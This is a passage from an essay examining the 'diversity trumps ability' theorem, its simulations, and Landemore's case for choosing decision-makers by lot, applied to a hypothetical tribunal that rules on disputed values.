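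Grim and colleagues conclude that random groups win roughly where it is doubtful that the best performers are experts at all. This is slightly too simple, since at factors of 1 to 3 the best solvers already had a recognisable skill and the random group still won. A group of experts can lose because they all have the same skill. If all nine members have a step of 1, eight of those steps are redundant.

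Reijula and Kuorikoski also gave ability a real role. They added a "stairway", a series of points with steadily rising values, to the random landscape. If the stairs are 5 and 12 points apart, for example, a solver needs steps of both sizes to climb them. When a stairway required few step sizes and the groups were small, the best solvers clearly won. When it required many step sizes and the groups were large, random groups had a slight advantage.

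### Conditions that favour random groups

Which group wins depends on how many methods are available as well as on smoothness. Grim and colleagues found that at a smoothing factor of 8, the best group won with steps up to 12, but the random group won again when steps could be as long as 24. They suggest, as a very rough "rule of three", that random groups win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. One likely reason is that the best solvers keep choosing the same few steps, while a random group draws on the whole range.

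Increasing the group size also helps random groups relative to expert groups, at least up to nine members, the largest size Grim and colleagues tried. A group of three random members lacks many of the methods, so individual skill matters more at that size.

How a group works together also matters. Hong and Page reported that it made no difference whether members took turns or searched at the same time, but Grim and colleagues found a large difference on smoother landscapes. In their "tournament", all the members search from the same point, report what they found, and start the next round from the best point anyone reached. With steps longer than about 10, this gave random groups a strong advantage, including in many cases where the best group had won when members took turns.

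Groups that mixed the best solvers with random ones often did better still. In tournaments with steps up to 12, any mixture beat a group made up entirely of either kind, and groups of nine did best with three or four of the best solvers. When members took turns on smooth landscapes, groups did best with seven or eight of the best solvers, but one or two random members were still better than none. Someone choosing a real group can't be sure how smooth the problem is, and so has good reason to mix the two.

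Random selection may also work less well in practice than in the models, where every approach is equally likely to be drawn. If nine in ten people approach a question the same way, a random panel of ten will include about nine of them. An organiser who wants a range of approaches would then have to look for people who think differently.

### A model without the effect

Hong and Page introduced their general approach in 2001 with a different model, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. Each solver has a set of "flips", which reverse certain decisions, and keeps a flip only if it improves the result. When Reijula and Kuorikoski programmed this model with 20 decisions and three flips per solver, they found no systematic difference in performance between random groups and groups of the best solvers. When they always used the same starting point and order of flips, the group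 of the best solvers did better, because its members had already done well from that starting point.

They attribute the absence of a diversity effect to how few strings flips can reach. Making the same flip twice cancels it, so a solver with four flips can reach at most 2⁴ = 16 strings, however many strings there are. They conclude that an extra flip adds little. But by their formula, each extra flip doubles the number of reachable strings, so this explanation is incomplete. A group that accepts only improvements may get stuck long before it has tried most of the strings it could reach. Whatever the explanation, the diversity effect is absent from a model that Hong and Page themselves designed to represent diverse problem solving, so it isn't a general feature of groups with different methods.

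### Misunderstandings

The 2004 simulation assumes that group members understand one another perfectly. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, added errors to the reports members pass on. They ran the model 8,400 times and focused on the 2,100 runs with steps up to 20. Groups had nine members, and the smoothing factor ranged from 4 to 16.

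In one version, the error grows with the difference between the two solvers. Suppose a solver with steps (1, 2, 3) finds a good point at position 2 and reports it to a solver with steps (10, 1, 7). Their steps differ by 9, 1 and 4, for a total of 14. The error is half of that, or 7, so the second solver starts from position 9 instead of 2. With these errors, random groups that took turns did worse than the best group at every level of smoothness, because each member passed on the earlier mistakes and added another. The errors did less damage in tournaments, where a group makes only one per round. As Hankins and colleagues say, this version is a worst case for diverse groups, because the errors fall mainly on them by design.

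In Hankins and colleagues' simulations without errors, random groups beat the best group on rugged landscapes but lost that advantage on smooth ones, much as in the earlier studies. With errors, the results varied widely. In some versions, errors helped turn-taking random groups relative to the best group, and they know of no obvious reason for this. In others, errors helped the best group, perhaps by moving its members off a point where they would all have stopped.

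Some of these findings may be due to how two versions of the simulation generate errors. In both, the computer draws the reported position from a distribution whose average is the true position and whose spread grows with the position's number. In the more extreme version, a report about point 1,000 is typically wrong by hundreds of points, while one about point 2 is wrong by only one or two. Since the numbering is arbitrary, results that depend on these versions deserve little weight. The result for errors that grow with difference doesn't have this problem, and it fits the common-sense worry that a group can lose the benefits of diversity if its members misunderstand one another.

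### How robust the result is

The political theorist Ryota Sakai looked for what these variants have in common in a 2020 review that drew on 352 articles. Landemore and Sakai widened the search to 2,662 records that cite either Hong and Page's paper or Page's book in a 2024 conference draft, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*. They conclude that the models generally support including ordinary citizens in decisions, but also support bringing in experts in some contexts. They argue that experts are most reliable when the probabilities are known, and that the balance should shift towards larger groups of non-experts as uncertainty grows.

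This fits the findings on smoothness, but agreement among the models is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of records. Most of the records aren't models, and most of the models derive from one design. If they share a mistaken assumption, finding the same result in many of them doesn't correct it.

Models with other origins give some independent support. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) reviewed six families of models and found that groups usually reach better solutions if something keeps different ideas alive for longer before everyone agrees. In one model, teams combine ingredients into a cure for a virus, and small teams that meet only occasionally do better than a population in which everyone sees everything at once. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) found that groups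 can do better if members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own instead of always copying the best one. Maintaining diversity takes more time, however, and the benefit can disappear when the problem is simple or the members' interests conflict.

However, according to Smaldino and colleagues, all six families assume that the problem is well specified, that members agree on how good each solution is, and that their goals are aligned. Hankins and colleagues also assume agreement about the quality of solutions, and admit that this is restrictive because people with different perspectives often disagree about what counts as a good solution. A rare exception is the 2025 article *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, in which simulated scientists who apply different standards reach, under certain conditions, more satisfying results than scientists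 who share a single standard.

### Whether skill at judging values carries over

Like the theorem, these simulations fit a value tribunal only if it is choosing among many possible rules. (Other models, such as Duijf's in *Diversity and ability*, are more suitable for a choice between two verdicts.) If the rules formed a random landscape, knowing that one rule was good would give no clue about a nearly identical rule, and someone who had ruled wisely on forced marriage would be no more likely than anyone else to rule wisely on forced labour. This is hard to believe, because both cases depend on consent, and a judge who has learned to recognise consent given under threat can use that skill in both.

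Small differences can still matter enormously. Most people would let their neighbours do what they like with their own paperclips, but not with their own slaves. A rule that lets people use their property as they wish is harmless until someone's property includes a person, where the landscape has a cliff. Such sudden changes don't make skill useless, because a judge who always asks whether anyone involved can suffer will find the same cliff in many other cases. Similarly, in the stairway model, neighbouring points mostly have unrelated values, but solvers with the right steps can still exploit the pattern. The choice of a tribunal should depend on whether people who judge one kind of case well also judge other kinds well.

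The test that Grim and colleagues used on solvers could in principle be used on people. The same judges would rule on two sets of cases, such as marriage customs and the treatment of animals, and a researcher would check whether their scores on one set predicted their scores on the other. A strong correlation would be a reason to choose people with a good record. If the correlation were close to zero, a good record would be mostly luck, and choosing members with many different approaches would make more sense.

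It is hard to score the rulings without already knowing which values are abhorrent. A researcher could score parts of the task, such as whether judges know what a practice involves, whether they predict its effects correctly, and whether they change their verdict when only the name of the culture changes. These skills probably carry over to some extent, because people need much the same skills elsewhere. But a well-informed and consistent sadist could pass all these tests. Agreement among experienced judges would also be weak evidence that they are right, since they may have learned the same mistakes from the same teachers.

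Even if skill does carry over, the tribunal shouldn't necessarily consist of only the most skilled. By the rule of three, random groups can still do better if the range of available methods is wide enough, and nobody knows how to measure that range, or the smoothness of the landscape, for moral questions. The simulations better support a mixed tribunal, with some members who have shown that they get facts right and reason consistently, and others chosen because they approach the cases differently.

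## Landemore's argument from cognitive diversity to inclusive decisions

An organiser can choose members for their skill only if somebody knows in advance which skills the group will need. Landemore (2018) argues in *What Does It Mean to Take Diversity Seriously?* that nobody knows this in politics, because an all-purpose assembly has to deal with unforeseeable problems. Landemore concludes that a good strategy is to pick the members at random from the population.

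### The steps of the argument

Landemore has developed the argument in several works. Put together, its steps are:

1. Nobody can predict which problems a society will face over the medium to long term, so nobody knows which ways of thinking will help.
2. When a group deliberates, its cognitive diversity matters more than its members' average ability, as long as they are reasonably competent.
3. People think differently from one another, so the cheapest way to get cognitive diversity is to include more people.
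4. Including everyone therefore makes good decisions more likely, even if it lowers average ability somewhat.
5. When there are too many people for all of them to deliberate, a random sample preserves their diversity better than an election does.

The claim that diversity matters more than ability comes from the Hong–Page theorem. To link diversity with group size, Landemore points out that people are born with different mental abilities and have different experiences, while people who trained in the same school and trade tend to think alike. These are sensible generalisations, but Landemore describes the argument as "purely a priori". It concerns an idealised democracy, and Landemore leaves open how far real democracies resemble it.

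In this ideal, people first deliberate to find and compare options, and then they vote. A vote can't weed out bad ideas the way a discussion can, so for voting Landemore claims only that diversity matters as much as ability. She bases this claim on another of Page's results, that when people guess a number, the squared error of the group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Romaniega quotes Landemore as inferring that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as an extra unit of ability.

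Romaniega objects that the variance of the guesses can't simply change while their average squared error stays fixed. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people both guess 100. If a third person guesses 160, the variance rises from 0 to 800, but the average squared error rises from 0 to 1,200. The group's average guess is now 120, so its squared error rises from 0 to 400.

Landemore accepts that majority rule can amplify mistakes that voters share. If citizens share racist prejudices, for example, a single citizen picked at random might decide better than the majority. Landemore thinks this is unlikely among minimally sophisticated voters in a liberal society that encourages dissent. But a value tribunal may have to rule on questions where a whole society shares a prejudice, and some of those societies discourage dissent.

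### The muggings on the bridge

Landemore's main example is a series of muggings on the Court Street Bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, between the Wooster Square neighbourhood and downtown. The police, the experts in the story, consider catching the muggers or deterring them by keeping a police car near the bridge. A wider group, which Landemore says includes police, concerned citizens, railway engineers, city officials and accountants, thinks of installing solar lamps. The lamps may deter muggers better, and they meet the technical and budgetary limits. The group succeeds because it considers the design of the bridge instead of treating the muggings purely as a problem for the police.

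The story is a slightly idealised version of a real case, and it shows how an outsider can help specialists who have framed a problem too narrowly. But it's a weak argument for choosing people at random. A random dozen residents of New Haven would probably not include a railway engineer. The group in the story looks more like a panel of different specialists, plus some people who use the bridge. The story also doesn't clearly show that a diverse group did better than an able one, because the police were experts in policing, not lighting, and an able urban planner might have thought of lamps at once.

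Landemore also uses the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single juror doubts that the defendant is guilty. The jurors' discussion brings out facts and arguments that nobody had put together before, and the jury acquits. Landemore concludes that a little cognitive diversity can make up for a lot of individual incompetence. The jurors are all men, so whatever diversity helps them isn't diversity of sex. The scriptwriter also made the dissenter right, while a persuasive dissenter on a real jury may be wrong.

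### Numbers and lotteries

Landemore generalises "diversity trumps ability" into a "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem", according to which the number of people matters most to the intelligence of a deliberating group. Romaniega points out that this isn't a theorem. It combines Hong and Page's result with the assumption that larger groups are more diverse. Landemore concedes that this won't always be true, but defends it as more plausible than assuming that smaller groups are more diverse.

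If one person in a hundred has the perspective that a problem requires, a random group of 12 has about an 11% chance of including at least one such person. The chance is about 84% for a group of 185, the size of a recent French citizens' assembly on end-of-life care, and over 99% for a group of 500, the size of the council that ancient Athens chose by lot. So Landemore is right that larger groups are likely to cover more perspectives, but a tribunal of a dozen would get little of this benefit. For a group of any size to benefit, someone with the right idea must also speak up and persuade the rest.

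Adding members doesn't help if the population they are drawn from lacks the perspective. Landemore's 2026 book, *Politics Without Politicians*, praises Athens for making ordinary citizens the source of its laws. The Mises Institute's review, *Does Democracy Require Conformity and Equality?*, quotes the book as reporting that the only experts who directly supported these lawmakers were slaves. A larger council of citizens would still not have included a slave's view of slavery. Similarly, a tribunal drawn by lot from one country will miss perspectives that exist only in other countries.

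Landemore prefers a plain lottery to more deliberate ways of getting diversity. She is sceptical of stratified sampling, which draws lots separately within categories such as age or region, partly because the categories are hard to define. Quotas for different kinds of expert would work only if people knew in advance which expertise politics requires. However, she says in a footnote to the same essay that if cognitive diversity correlates with gender or ethnic diversity, then positive discrimination is good for the quality of decisions as well as for fairness. She doesn't argue in the essay that they do correlate. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with her doubts about categories, since nobody can favour an under-represented group without first defining it.

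The case for a plain lottery depends on not knowing what the group will have to decide. It applies well to a standing tribunal that will hear unknown cases for decades, but not to one that meets to rule on a single marriage custom, because the organisers can already name some of the people whose knowledge it will need.

### What counts as a right answer

Landemore assumes there is a standard of correctness but sets aside the philosophical question of what it is. The 2012 essay mentions peace, economic development and low infant mortality as standards by which researchers can compare democracies with other regimes. In the New Haven bridge example, the standard is safety. Landemore chose the example partly because safety is less controversial than, say, what would make a health care reform just and efficient.

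But Landemore also intends the argument to cover controversial cases. The 2012 essay describes politics as a search for answers to collective problems "and the question of justice". In a 2026 debate, Wisdom of Crowds' *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, Landemore argued that collective intelligence can help answer even moral questions, such as those about euthanasia. The writer Osita Nwanevu replied that many of the deepest political conflicts are about values. In his view, expert testimony cannot settle whether the state should have the power to execute someone.

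Expert testimony can settle part of that dispute, such as how often courts convict innocent people. For the rest, Landemore's argument needs a standard for ranking the answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. The bridge example doesn't provide one, and Landemore's model sets aside fundamental differences of value. The philosopher Stephen Stich and others have objected to this omission.

Landemore comes closer to defending collective moral judgement in discussing the Greek thinker Protagoras, who observed that the Athenians let only specialists advise them on building ships but let everybody speak about the public good. On Landemore's reading, for some questions nobody can identify the experts in advance, except the group itself. That is a good reason not to hand a value tribunal to a few supposed moral experts, but it doesn't show that the whole group will get the answers right, because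 it's possible that nobody is reliable.

### Quirk on the simulations

The political scientist Paul Quirk objected that Landemore's claim about diversity rested mainly on computer experiments that were strongly biased towards that result and had almost no bearing on real politics. He noticed that a simulated solver's success depended largely on luck, which Grim and colleagues later confirmed.

Landemore replied to Quirk and other critics in 2014. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, Landemore treats the simulation as an example that Hong and Page added "to provide intuition" for their theorem. Landemore also defended using a simple model to compare more and less inclusive forms of government, and a simple model can be useful for this. But the 2004 simulation breaks the theorem's conditions, so it can't illustrate the theorem, and the theorem doesn't establish how a group of any particular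 size will perform. Landemore therefore needs the simulation as evidence in its own right, and Quirk's criticism of that use is sound.

Quirk also thought that Landemore compared abstract types of government and ignored how well real institutions combine information from many sources. For example, the New Haven police could have phoned an engineer. A small tribunal that calls many witnesses might hear more perspectives than a large one that calls none.

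### Ancell and Brennan on competence

The philosopher Aaron Ancell argued in 2017 that Hong and Page's results count against Landemore's conclusion, because they suggest some undemocratic bodies would make better decisions than a democracy. An organiser could, for instance, exclude the least competent people and then look for diversity among the rest. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends "epistocracy", in which people with more political knowledge have more political power.

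Landemore has several answers to this kind of worry. In 2012, Landemore argued that surveys of what voters know measure the ignorance of individuals, and can't show that a group is incompetent unless they also measure its cognitive diversity. In a 2021 exchange with Brennan, which Romaniega quotes, Landemore adds that deliberation filters out bad input, so one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome" and will at most cause a delay. Landemore considers excluding people riskier, because sooner or later the group will miss a voice it needed, and the harm might be huge.

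Romaniega answers that deliberation is sure to filter out bad input only if, as the Hong–Page theorem assumes, no member ever makes things worse. In his own theorem, a group gets stuck because a single member sometimes makes things worse. Uncertainty about people's abilities is therefore also a reason for caution about including them. He suggests that a corrected version of "numbers trump ability" would include everyone above some threshold of ability, but he doesn't endorse that version either, because he thinks we can learn little about politics from the Hong–Page theorem.

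Landemore's side can argue that a test of political knowledge would tend to exclude people with similar experiences, such as poverty. This is a better reply than the claim that extra voices do no harm. Political knowledge is concentrated among white, well-educated and financially secure men, according to research cited by the political scientist Hayley Stevenson in *The Wisdom of the Many in Global Governance* (2016), so the members who remain after a test might all be ignorant of the same things. A tribunal could reduce the problem by informing its members after choosing them, as citizens' assemblies do when they call experts.

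### Benson on recognising a better answer

Landemore's argument works only if members recognise a better answer when they hear it. Landemore calls this assuming an "oracle", a machine, person or intuition that reveals how good each proposal is. In one of Landemore's examples, three members of the French parliament are choosing a city for a new programme. The member from Calvados suggests Marseille, worth 7 out of 10. The member from Corrèze suggests Paris, worth 8, and everyone agrees that it's better. The member from Pas-de-Calais then suggests Grenoble, worth 9. This prompts the member from Calvados to think of Caen, worth 10, and they all settle on it.

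Real politicians might not agree so easily. Caen is the capital of Calvados, so the others might suspect the member who proposed it of seeking money for constituents. Even if they trusted one another, they would have no list of values to consult. The political theorist Jonathan Benson objects on similar grounds that political problems are more complex than the oracle assumption implies.

Landemore had already defended the assumption in 2014, arguing that members don't need to know exactly how good each option is, as long as a better one looks better to everyone once somebody proposes it. The example is the Wason task, a logic puzzle that people get wrong about 90% of the time, though about 95% recognise the right solution after someone explains it. Groups therefore do much better at it than individuals.

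One person can demonstrate the puzzle's solution to another in a minute, but the residents can't demonstrate in a meeting that solar lamps will reduce muggings. They have to predict it, and they will find out whether they were right only after they install the lamps. Landemore accepts that choosing among options whose values people don't know resembles prediction, and that in prediction diversity matters only as much as ability. So if Benson is right about most political problems, diversity doesn't trump ability in them even by Landemore's own account. A value tribunal is in a worse position than the residents, because its members may never get evidence of whether they were right.

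### The missing conditions and unanimity

Landemore lists four conditions for the theorem, including that the problem is difficult and the members are relatively smart, and calls each fairly reasonable. The list follows Page's book. Romaniega objects that it leaves out several conditions the proof requires, including that no solver ever makes things worse and that there are unlimited copies of each solver. Landemore has also said that a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega replies that the theorem assumes that a bunch of Einsteins can do no more than one Einstein.

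He also finds a contradiction in Landemore's argument. Under the theorem's conditions, a group stops only when every member is stuck at the same option, so it always ends in agreement. Yet she writes that deliberation "rarely produces unanimity", and in her 2014 reply she denies that the argument has to assume disagreement away. If real groups seldom reach unanimity, they seldom meet the theorem's conditions.

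Landemore could answer that real deliberation often runs out of time, whereas in the theorem it continues until nobody can improve the result. This would explain the disagreement, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold, because a group that stops early may stop at a poor option. The members then have to vote, and Landemore doesn't claim that diversity matters more than ability in voting.

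A more modest claim can survive these objections. According to the abstract of a recent article, *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, diversity "doesn't really trump ability" but can help with "baton-passing", in which one person continues from where another got stuck. The solar lamps are a good example of baton-passing, which doesn't require a random group to beat a group of experts.

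### Landemore's recent restatements

*Politics Without Politicians* argues for replacing elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot. It still relies on the theorem, which it calls "much debated". In a passage the Mises Institute quotes, Landemore says the theorem suggested a reason to include "even the most ignorant citizens", which is that we are more likely to solve our problems if we do.

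The book also has arguments for lotteries that don't depend on the theorem. Landemore writes in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, a summary of the book, that elections favour people who are ambitious, wealthy and well connected, and leave out "the shy". Laws respond more to the preferences of rich voters even in countries such as Norway and Sweden, according to a passage quoted by The Nation (2026). These are good reasons to expect an elected tribunal to be biased towards the rich and confident, but they don't show that a randomly selected one would be right about which values are abhorrent.

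Landemore has changed her view of how groups become intelligent. In an interview in *Politics Without Politicians* with Chwalisz, who runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, Landemore says she once treated politics as a matter of reasoning and left out emotions. After watching French assemblies, she now thinks that a group gets the benefits of collective intelligence only if its members first form a bond, which she calls love. One former member of the end-of-life assembly recalled that participants let the facilitators write the report because they didn't trust each other to do it.

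This adds a demanding condition to the original argument. Hong and Page warned that groups of mixed identity often have less trust and more conflict, so a culturally mixed tribunal might need a long time together before its diversity helped. But hostile members can come to get along. In her summary of the book, Landemore describes an older man hostile to gay people and a young gay man who disliked each other on sight at the Irish Convention on the Constitution and became friends.

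Landemore also says that citizens' assemblies often outperform elected politicians in the quality of their proposals and in public acceptance. Polls provide some evidence of acceptance. Landemore reports that they found majority support for 13 of the French climate convention's 14 main proposals, all except a lower speed limit on motorways. Quality is harder to establish, particularly for moral questions. In *Policy by the People*, a review of the book, Ethan Porter admires how respectfully the members of the end-of-life assembly dealt with questions of right and wrong, but thinks that these questions have no one correct answer. If he is right, respectful discussion may still make a decision fairer or better informed, but it can't make the decision more likely to be correct.

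### Stevenson on global institutions

Stevenson extends Landemore's argument to international institutions such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. For Stevenson, the correct decision is the one that resolves a problem most effectively with the fewest unintended harms. Institutions are more likely to find it if people have the education and resources to take part, if the institutions are cognitively diverse, and if the public can share its knowledge with them.

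Stevenson doesn't think adding people is enough, because even the members of a large group may have similar experiences. The main example is the UN climate negotiations, which attract up to 15,000 delegates from nearly 200 countries. In earlier research, Stevenson and John Dryzek identified eight outlooks on climate change in the wider public debate and found only two well reflected in the negotiations. Most parties assumed that economic growth and environmental protection are compatible, given the right markets or regulation. Questions about whether growth can continue indefinitely, which are common in public debate, were absent.

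The IMF had a similar problem. A 2001 study found that its staff were overwhelmingly men with doctorates from North American universities, and that none had trained outside an industrialised country. The IMF's own evaluators later cited groupthink as a reason it failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

These cases show that representatives of many nations don't necessarily provide cognitive diversity, but Stevenson assumes that a wider range of life experiences and social positions would. Stevenson reports one proposal that the IMF hire more people from poorer countries, more officials with practical experience and more social science graduates. If the IMF did all this and its forecasts improved, nobody could tell whether nationality, experience or training had caused the improvement. Stevenson also doesn't compare the decisions of more and less diverse institutions, and calls the evidence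 on how diversity affects international negotiations inconclusive.

Stevenson's measure of diversity in the climate talks also differs from Landemore's concept, which concerns how people see and work on problems, not primarily their opinions or values. The eight outlooks on climate change include values. Someone who wants to limit economic growth and someone who wants a carbon market may disagree about what makes a good life as well as how to cut emissions. Adding the missing outlooks might therefore bring in value diversity, which the Hong–Page theorem rules out by giving everyone the same value function.

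Stevenson's discussion of Ebola fits Landemore's argument better. International agencies tend to treat an outbreak as a sudden emergency and try to stop it at its source. Others point to longer-term causes, such as deforestation, which brings people into closer contact with infected animals. Some local communities regard the disease as a permanent risk and have long had their own ways of controlling it. All of them want fewer people to die, so they can learn from one another without first settling a disagreement about values.

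Stevenson addresses disagreements about values using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is basic for a person who would hold it under all conceivable circumstances, and nonbasic otherwise. In Stevenson's example, Fred wants to prohibit child labour but might change his mind if it turned out that it went together with higher school enrolment, so his judgement is nonbasic and pooling knowledge could help him. Jane thinks armed warfare is wrong whatever the circumstances, so her judgement is basic. Stevenson accepts that there may be no neutral position from which to settle a dispute between Jane and someone who disagrees with her.

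Stevenson assumes that most disagreements in global politics are nonbasic, but calls the actual balance an open question. Stevenson suggests that when a disagreement is basic, the dissenters can often set up their own institution. This may work for climate policy or public health, where several institutions can operate side by side, but it wouldn't work for a value tribunal. If slaveholders set up a rival tribunal that approved of slavery, everyone else would still have to decide whether to give them a share of the settlement.

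## When the members disagree about values

People set up a value tribunal because they rank outcomes differently. If they all agreed on how good each possible ruling would be, they would only need a team to search for the best one. The Hong–Page theorem describes such a team, since it assumes that all the problem solvers share one value function. For a tribunal, this assumption matters more than any other in the theorem. An organiser could satisfy it by appointing only people who already rank the rulings alike, but that would decide whose values count before the tribunal heard a case.

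Romaniega makes the assumption explicit by first giving each problem solver its own value function, then assuming that all these functions are the same. He adds that standard political philosophy doesn't share this assumption. The rule that no solver ever makes things worse depends on the assumption, because when value functions differ, a step can improve a ruling by one member's ranking and worsen it by another's.

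### Two judges and three lists

Suppose two judges, Priya and Jonas, have to decide whose values to exclude from a settlement. Their current draft, list A, excludes only people who want to own slaves. List B also excludes sadists who want to torture. List C excludes both groups and closed religious communities, which teach their children nothing about other ways of life. The judges score the lists out of ten.

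| List | Excludes | Priya's score | Jonas's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Slaveholders | 2 | 2 |
| B | Slaveholders and sadists | 6 | 8 |
| C | Slaveholders, sadists and closed communities | 8 | 6 |

The judges agree about what life in the closed communities is like. Priya thinks keeping children so ignorant is abhorrent. Jonas thinks it is a mistake that others should tolerate, though he would put up with list C if that were the only way to keep out the sadists.

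If every change needs the consent of both judges, the outcome depends on who speaks first. They will leave A for whichever other list somebody mentions first, then stay there, because Jonas won't move from B to C and Priya won't move from C to B.

If the judges instead take turns changing the draft, as the theorem's solvers do, Priya will change B to C, Jonas will change C back to B, and they will never finish. Solvers with a shared value function can't cycle like this.

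The judges made progress when they left A, and both would agree. But a better search can't help them choose between B and C, because they have already found both.

### Stich's objections

Stephen Stich argued in 2014 that Landemore's argument must allow for value diversity to apply to the real world, and that allowing for it undermines the claim that democratic groups deliberate better than experts. One of his two objections is that deliberation may end early, as it does for Priya and Jonas. A rejected proposal may still prompt someone to think of another that everyone prefers, but nothing guarantees this.

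When deliberation ends early, the result depends more on individual ability, which favours experts. In Romaniega's example with four options and three solvers, if the discussion stops after one turn, a random group scores whatever its first speaker would have scored alone, about 0.71 on average, while the best solver scores 0.75. The random group's advantage in a full discussion came from the later turns.

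Experts who share values can also keep agreeing for longer. Engineers designing a bridge may do so, but it is doubtful that experts on a value tribunal would. Moral philosophers, the obvious candidates for such a panel, disagree about ends as much as anybody. If the experts on a panel did agree, it might be only because someone had picked them all from one school of thought.

Stich distinguishes disagreement about values from two other kinds. People with the same values may disagree about a policy's effects, and Stich thinks the theorem can survive this if their errors are not very large. They may also disagree about what kinds of things exist. Two people may share values and agree about when a fetus begins to feel pain, but disagree about whether it is the kind of thing that has rights. Landemore takes her argument to cover factual questions that people can check with their senses, but nobody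 can check this one that way. A tribunal with members from many cultures would probably face more such questions. Its members might all oppose wronging anyone, but disagree about whether moving a grave wrongs the person buried in it.

Stich's other objection is that when people rank outcomes differently, it is unclear what "the best decision" means until somebody says whose ranking to use. He allows one exception, which he links to Amartya Sen. If one option is better than another by everyone's ranking, it doesn't matter whose ranking is correct. This test ranks both B and C above A, but it doesn't rank B against C.

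Landemore could say that one ranking is correct, but then people who reject it may have no reason to want the procedure that satisfies it best. Suppose a mixed tribunal were better than a panel of experts at finding rules that protect children from ignorance. Jonas, who cares more about leaving communities alone, might prefer the panel because it would be worse at finding such rules.

This reply assumes that an argument for a procedure ought to convince the people it addresses. Stich defends the assumption because Landemore is recommending a means to an end, not giving an account of justice. Convincing people would be a bad test of whether a verdict is right, since slaveholders' objections don't make a ruling against slavery any worse. It is a better test of whether people will agree to have a tribunal. They have to accept the tribunal before it rules, and few would do so merely because it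 is good at applying a standard they reject.

### Provisional votes

Landemore suggested to Stich that a divided group could vote provisionally for one proposal, or one set of standards, and then continue deliberating. Stich doubts that this would work. If the group chooses wrongly, it may continue along a path that never leads to the best option. The members could guard against this by remembering every choice and going back to try the alternatives, but that would take an unrealistic amount of time. Ten choices between two alternatives already make 1,024 possible paths.

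Suppose a third judge sides with Jonas, and the tribunal adopts his standards provisionally. Its members will look for ways to interfere less with closed communities, and may never consider how to help children who grow up in them. If the tribunal later voted to adopt Priya's standards, it would start from a draft full of changes made to meet Jonas's.

A majority vote may also fail to settle on any list. Three judges might rank the lists C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Two of them would prefer C to B, two B to A, and two A to C. Whichever list the tribunal adopts, a majority would rather have another, so the person who decides when to stop voting decides the result.

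Landemore's account of voting gives little support to a vote on standards. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, she argues that deliberation is a tool for solving problems and majority rule is a tool for prediction. Jurors can be right or wrong about whether a defendant fired a gun, and voters can be right or wrong about whether a tax will raise revenue. But a vote between Priya's standards and Jonas's doesn't predict anything, so no later event could show that the majority was right.

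In her 2014 reply to critics, Landemore conceded much of this. She wrote that she was working with the economist Sasha Bourgeois-Gironde on a model that would bring value diversity back in. She also mentioned another paper by Stich, which tries to accommodate fundamental differences of value in ways her own approach does not.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter avoids the problem by giving up the independent standard. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter counts a democratic decision as legitimate if the process that produced it meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness. One of Peter's reasons is that valuing political equality only for its results fails to respect reasonable pluralism about values. Peter's view might justify obeying a diverse tribunal, but it is incompatible with the claim that such a tribunal is right more often.

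### Disagreement about means and about ends

In *The Difference*, Page separates disagreement about means from disagreement about ends, which he calls fundamental preferences. Disagreement about means can be useful, and only disagreement about ends creates a problem.

It's easy to confuse differences in perspective with differences in values. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) describes a series of bank advertisements in a Paris airport. One shows two identical glasses of water, captioned "half empty" and "half full" in French. Another shows two identical bitten apples, captioned "forbidden" and "recommended". The bank presents both as examples of different perspectives. But people who describe the glass differently may still agree about whether to refill it, while people who disagree about whether to forbid the apple may want different things.

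Page also thinks that differences in ends have indirect benefits, because people tend to acquire the skills that help them get what they want. Someone who cares about animals may learn a lot about how they behave, and someone who cares about religious freedom may know how past governments suppressed minorities. An organiser who chose only members with the same ends would probably lose some of this knowledge. So value diversity may be a source of a tribunal's cognitive diversity, even though it makes agreement harder.

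When members of a group feel they must represent their sex or ethnicity, they may bring in the fundamental preferences of that sex or ethnicity and lose track of the organisation's goals. Page therefore advises people to think as themselves and not as "a woman" or "an Asian". The advice suits a company, where somebody has already set the goal. It is harder to apply to a tribunal whose members disagree about what a good settlement would be. If a member from a closed community defends its way of life, the others may not be able to tell whether she has lost track of the tribunal's goal or is pursuing it.

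### Gaus on diverse perspectives

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that people who reason well from different values may agree that each of several rules is better than no rule, but disagree about which is best. Priya and Jonas are in much the same position with lists B and C.

Gaus's later book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) gives a more detailed account of how people's views of a just society can differ. Page's *The Imperative of Complexity* explains that the account covers which features of a society count as relevant, the standards for evaluating them, how to apply those standards to the features, and which societies resemble one another. People can differ on any of these. For example, Priya may count what children learn as a relevant feature of a community, while Jonas counts only whether anybody uses force.

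Gaus also argued that people can understand only societies fairly similar to their own, and that they change their idea of the best society as they get closer to it. A moral realist could accept both claims and still conclude that there is a single best answer that nobody knows yet. But the claims are reasons to doubt any tribunal that is confident it has found that answer.

Despite these doubts, Gaus thought that diverse perspectives could help a society improve. Reforms often depend on one another, so every small change may make things worse even though a larger one would make them better. Suppose a settlement excludes closed communities and has no fund to help people leave them. Admitting the communities without a fund might trap people in them, and creating a fund without admitting the communities would waste money. Doing both might be better than doing neither, but a tribunal that considers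 one change at a time will reject each and never do both.

Someone who sees the options differently may find the larger change easily. In Page's illustration, a university has to assign teachers to classes, set salaries and allocate students to classes. It can use a market, a bureaucracy or a vote for each task, which gives 27 possible arrangements. Suppose two arrangements differ in all three respects but each contains one bureaucracy. They look far apart to someone who counts the differences, but close together to someone who sorts arrangements by how many bureaucracies they contain.

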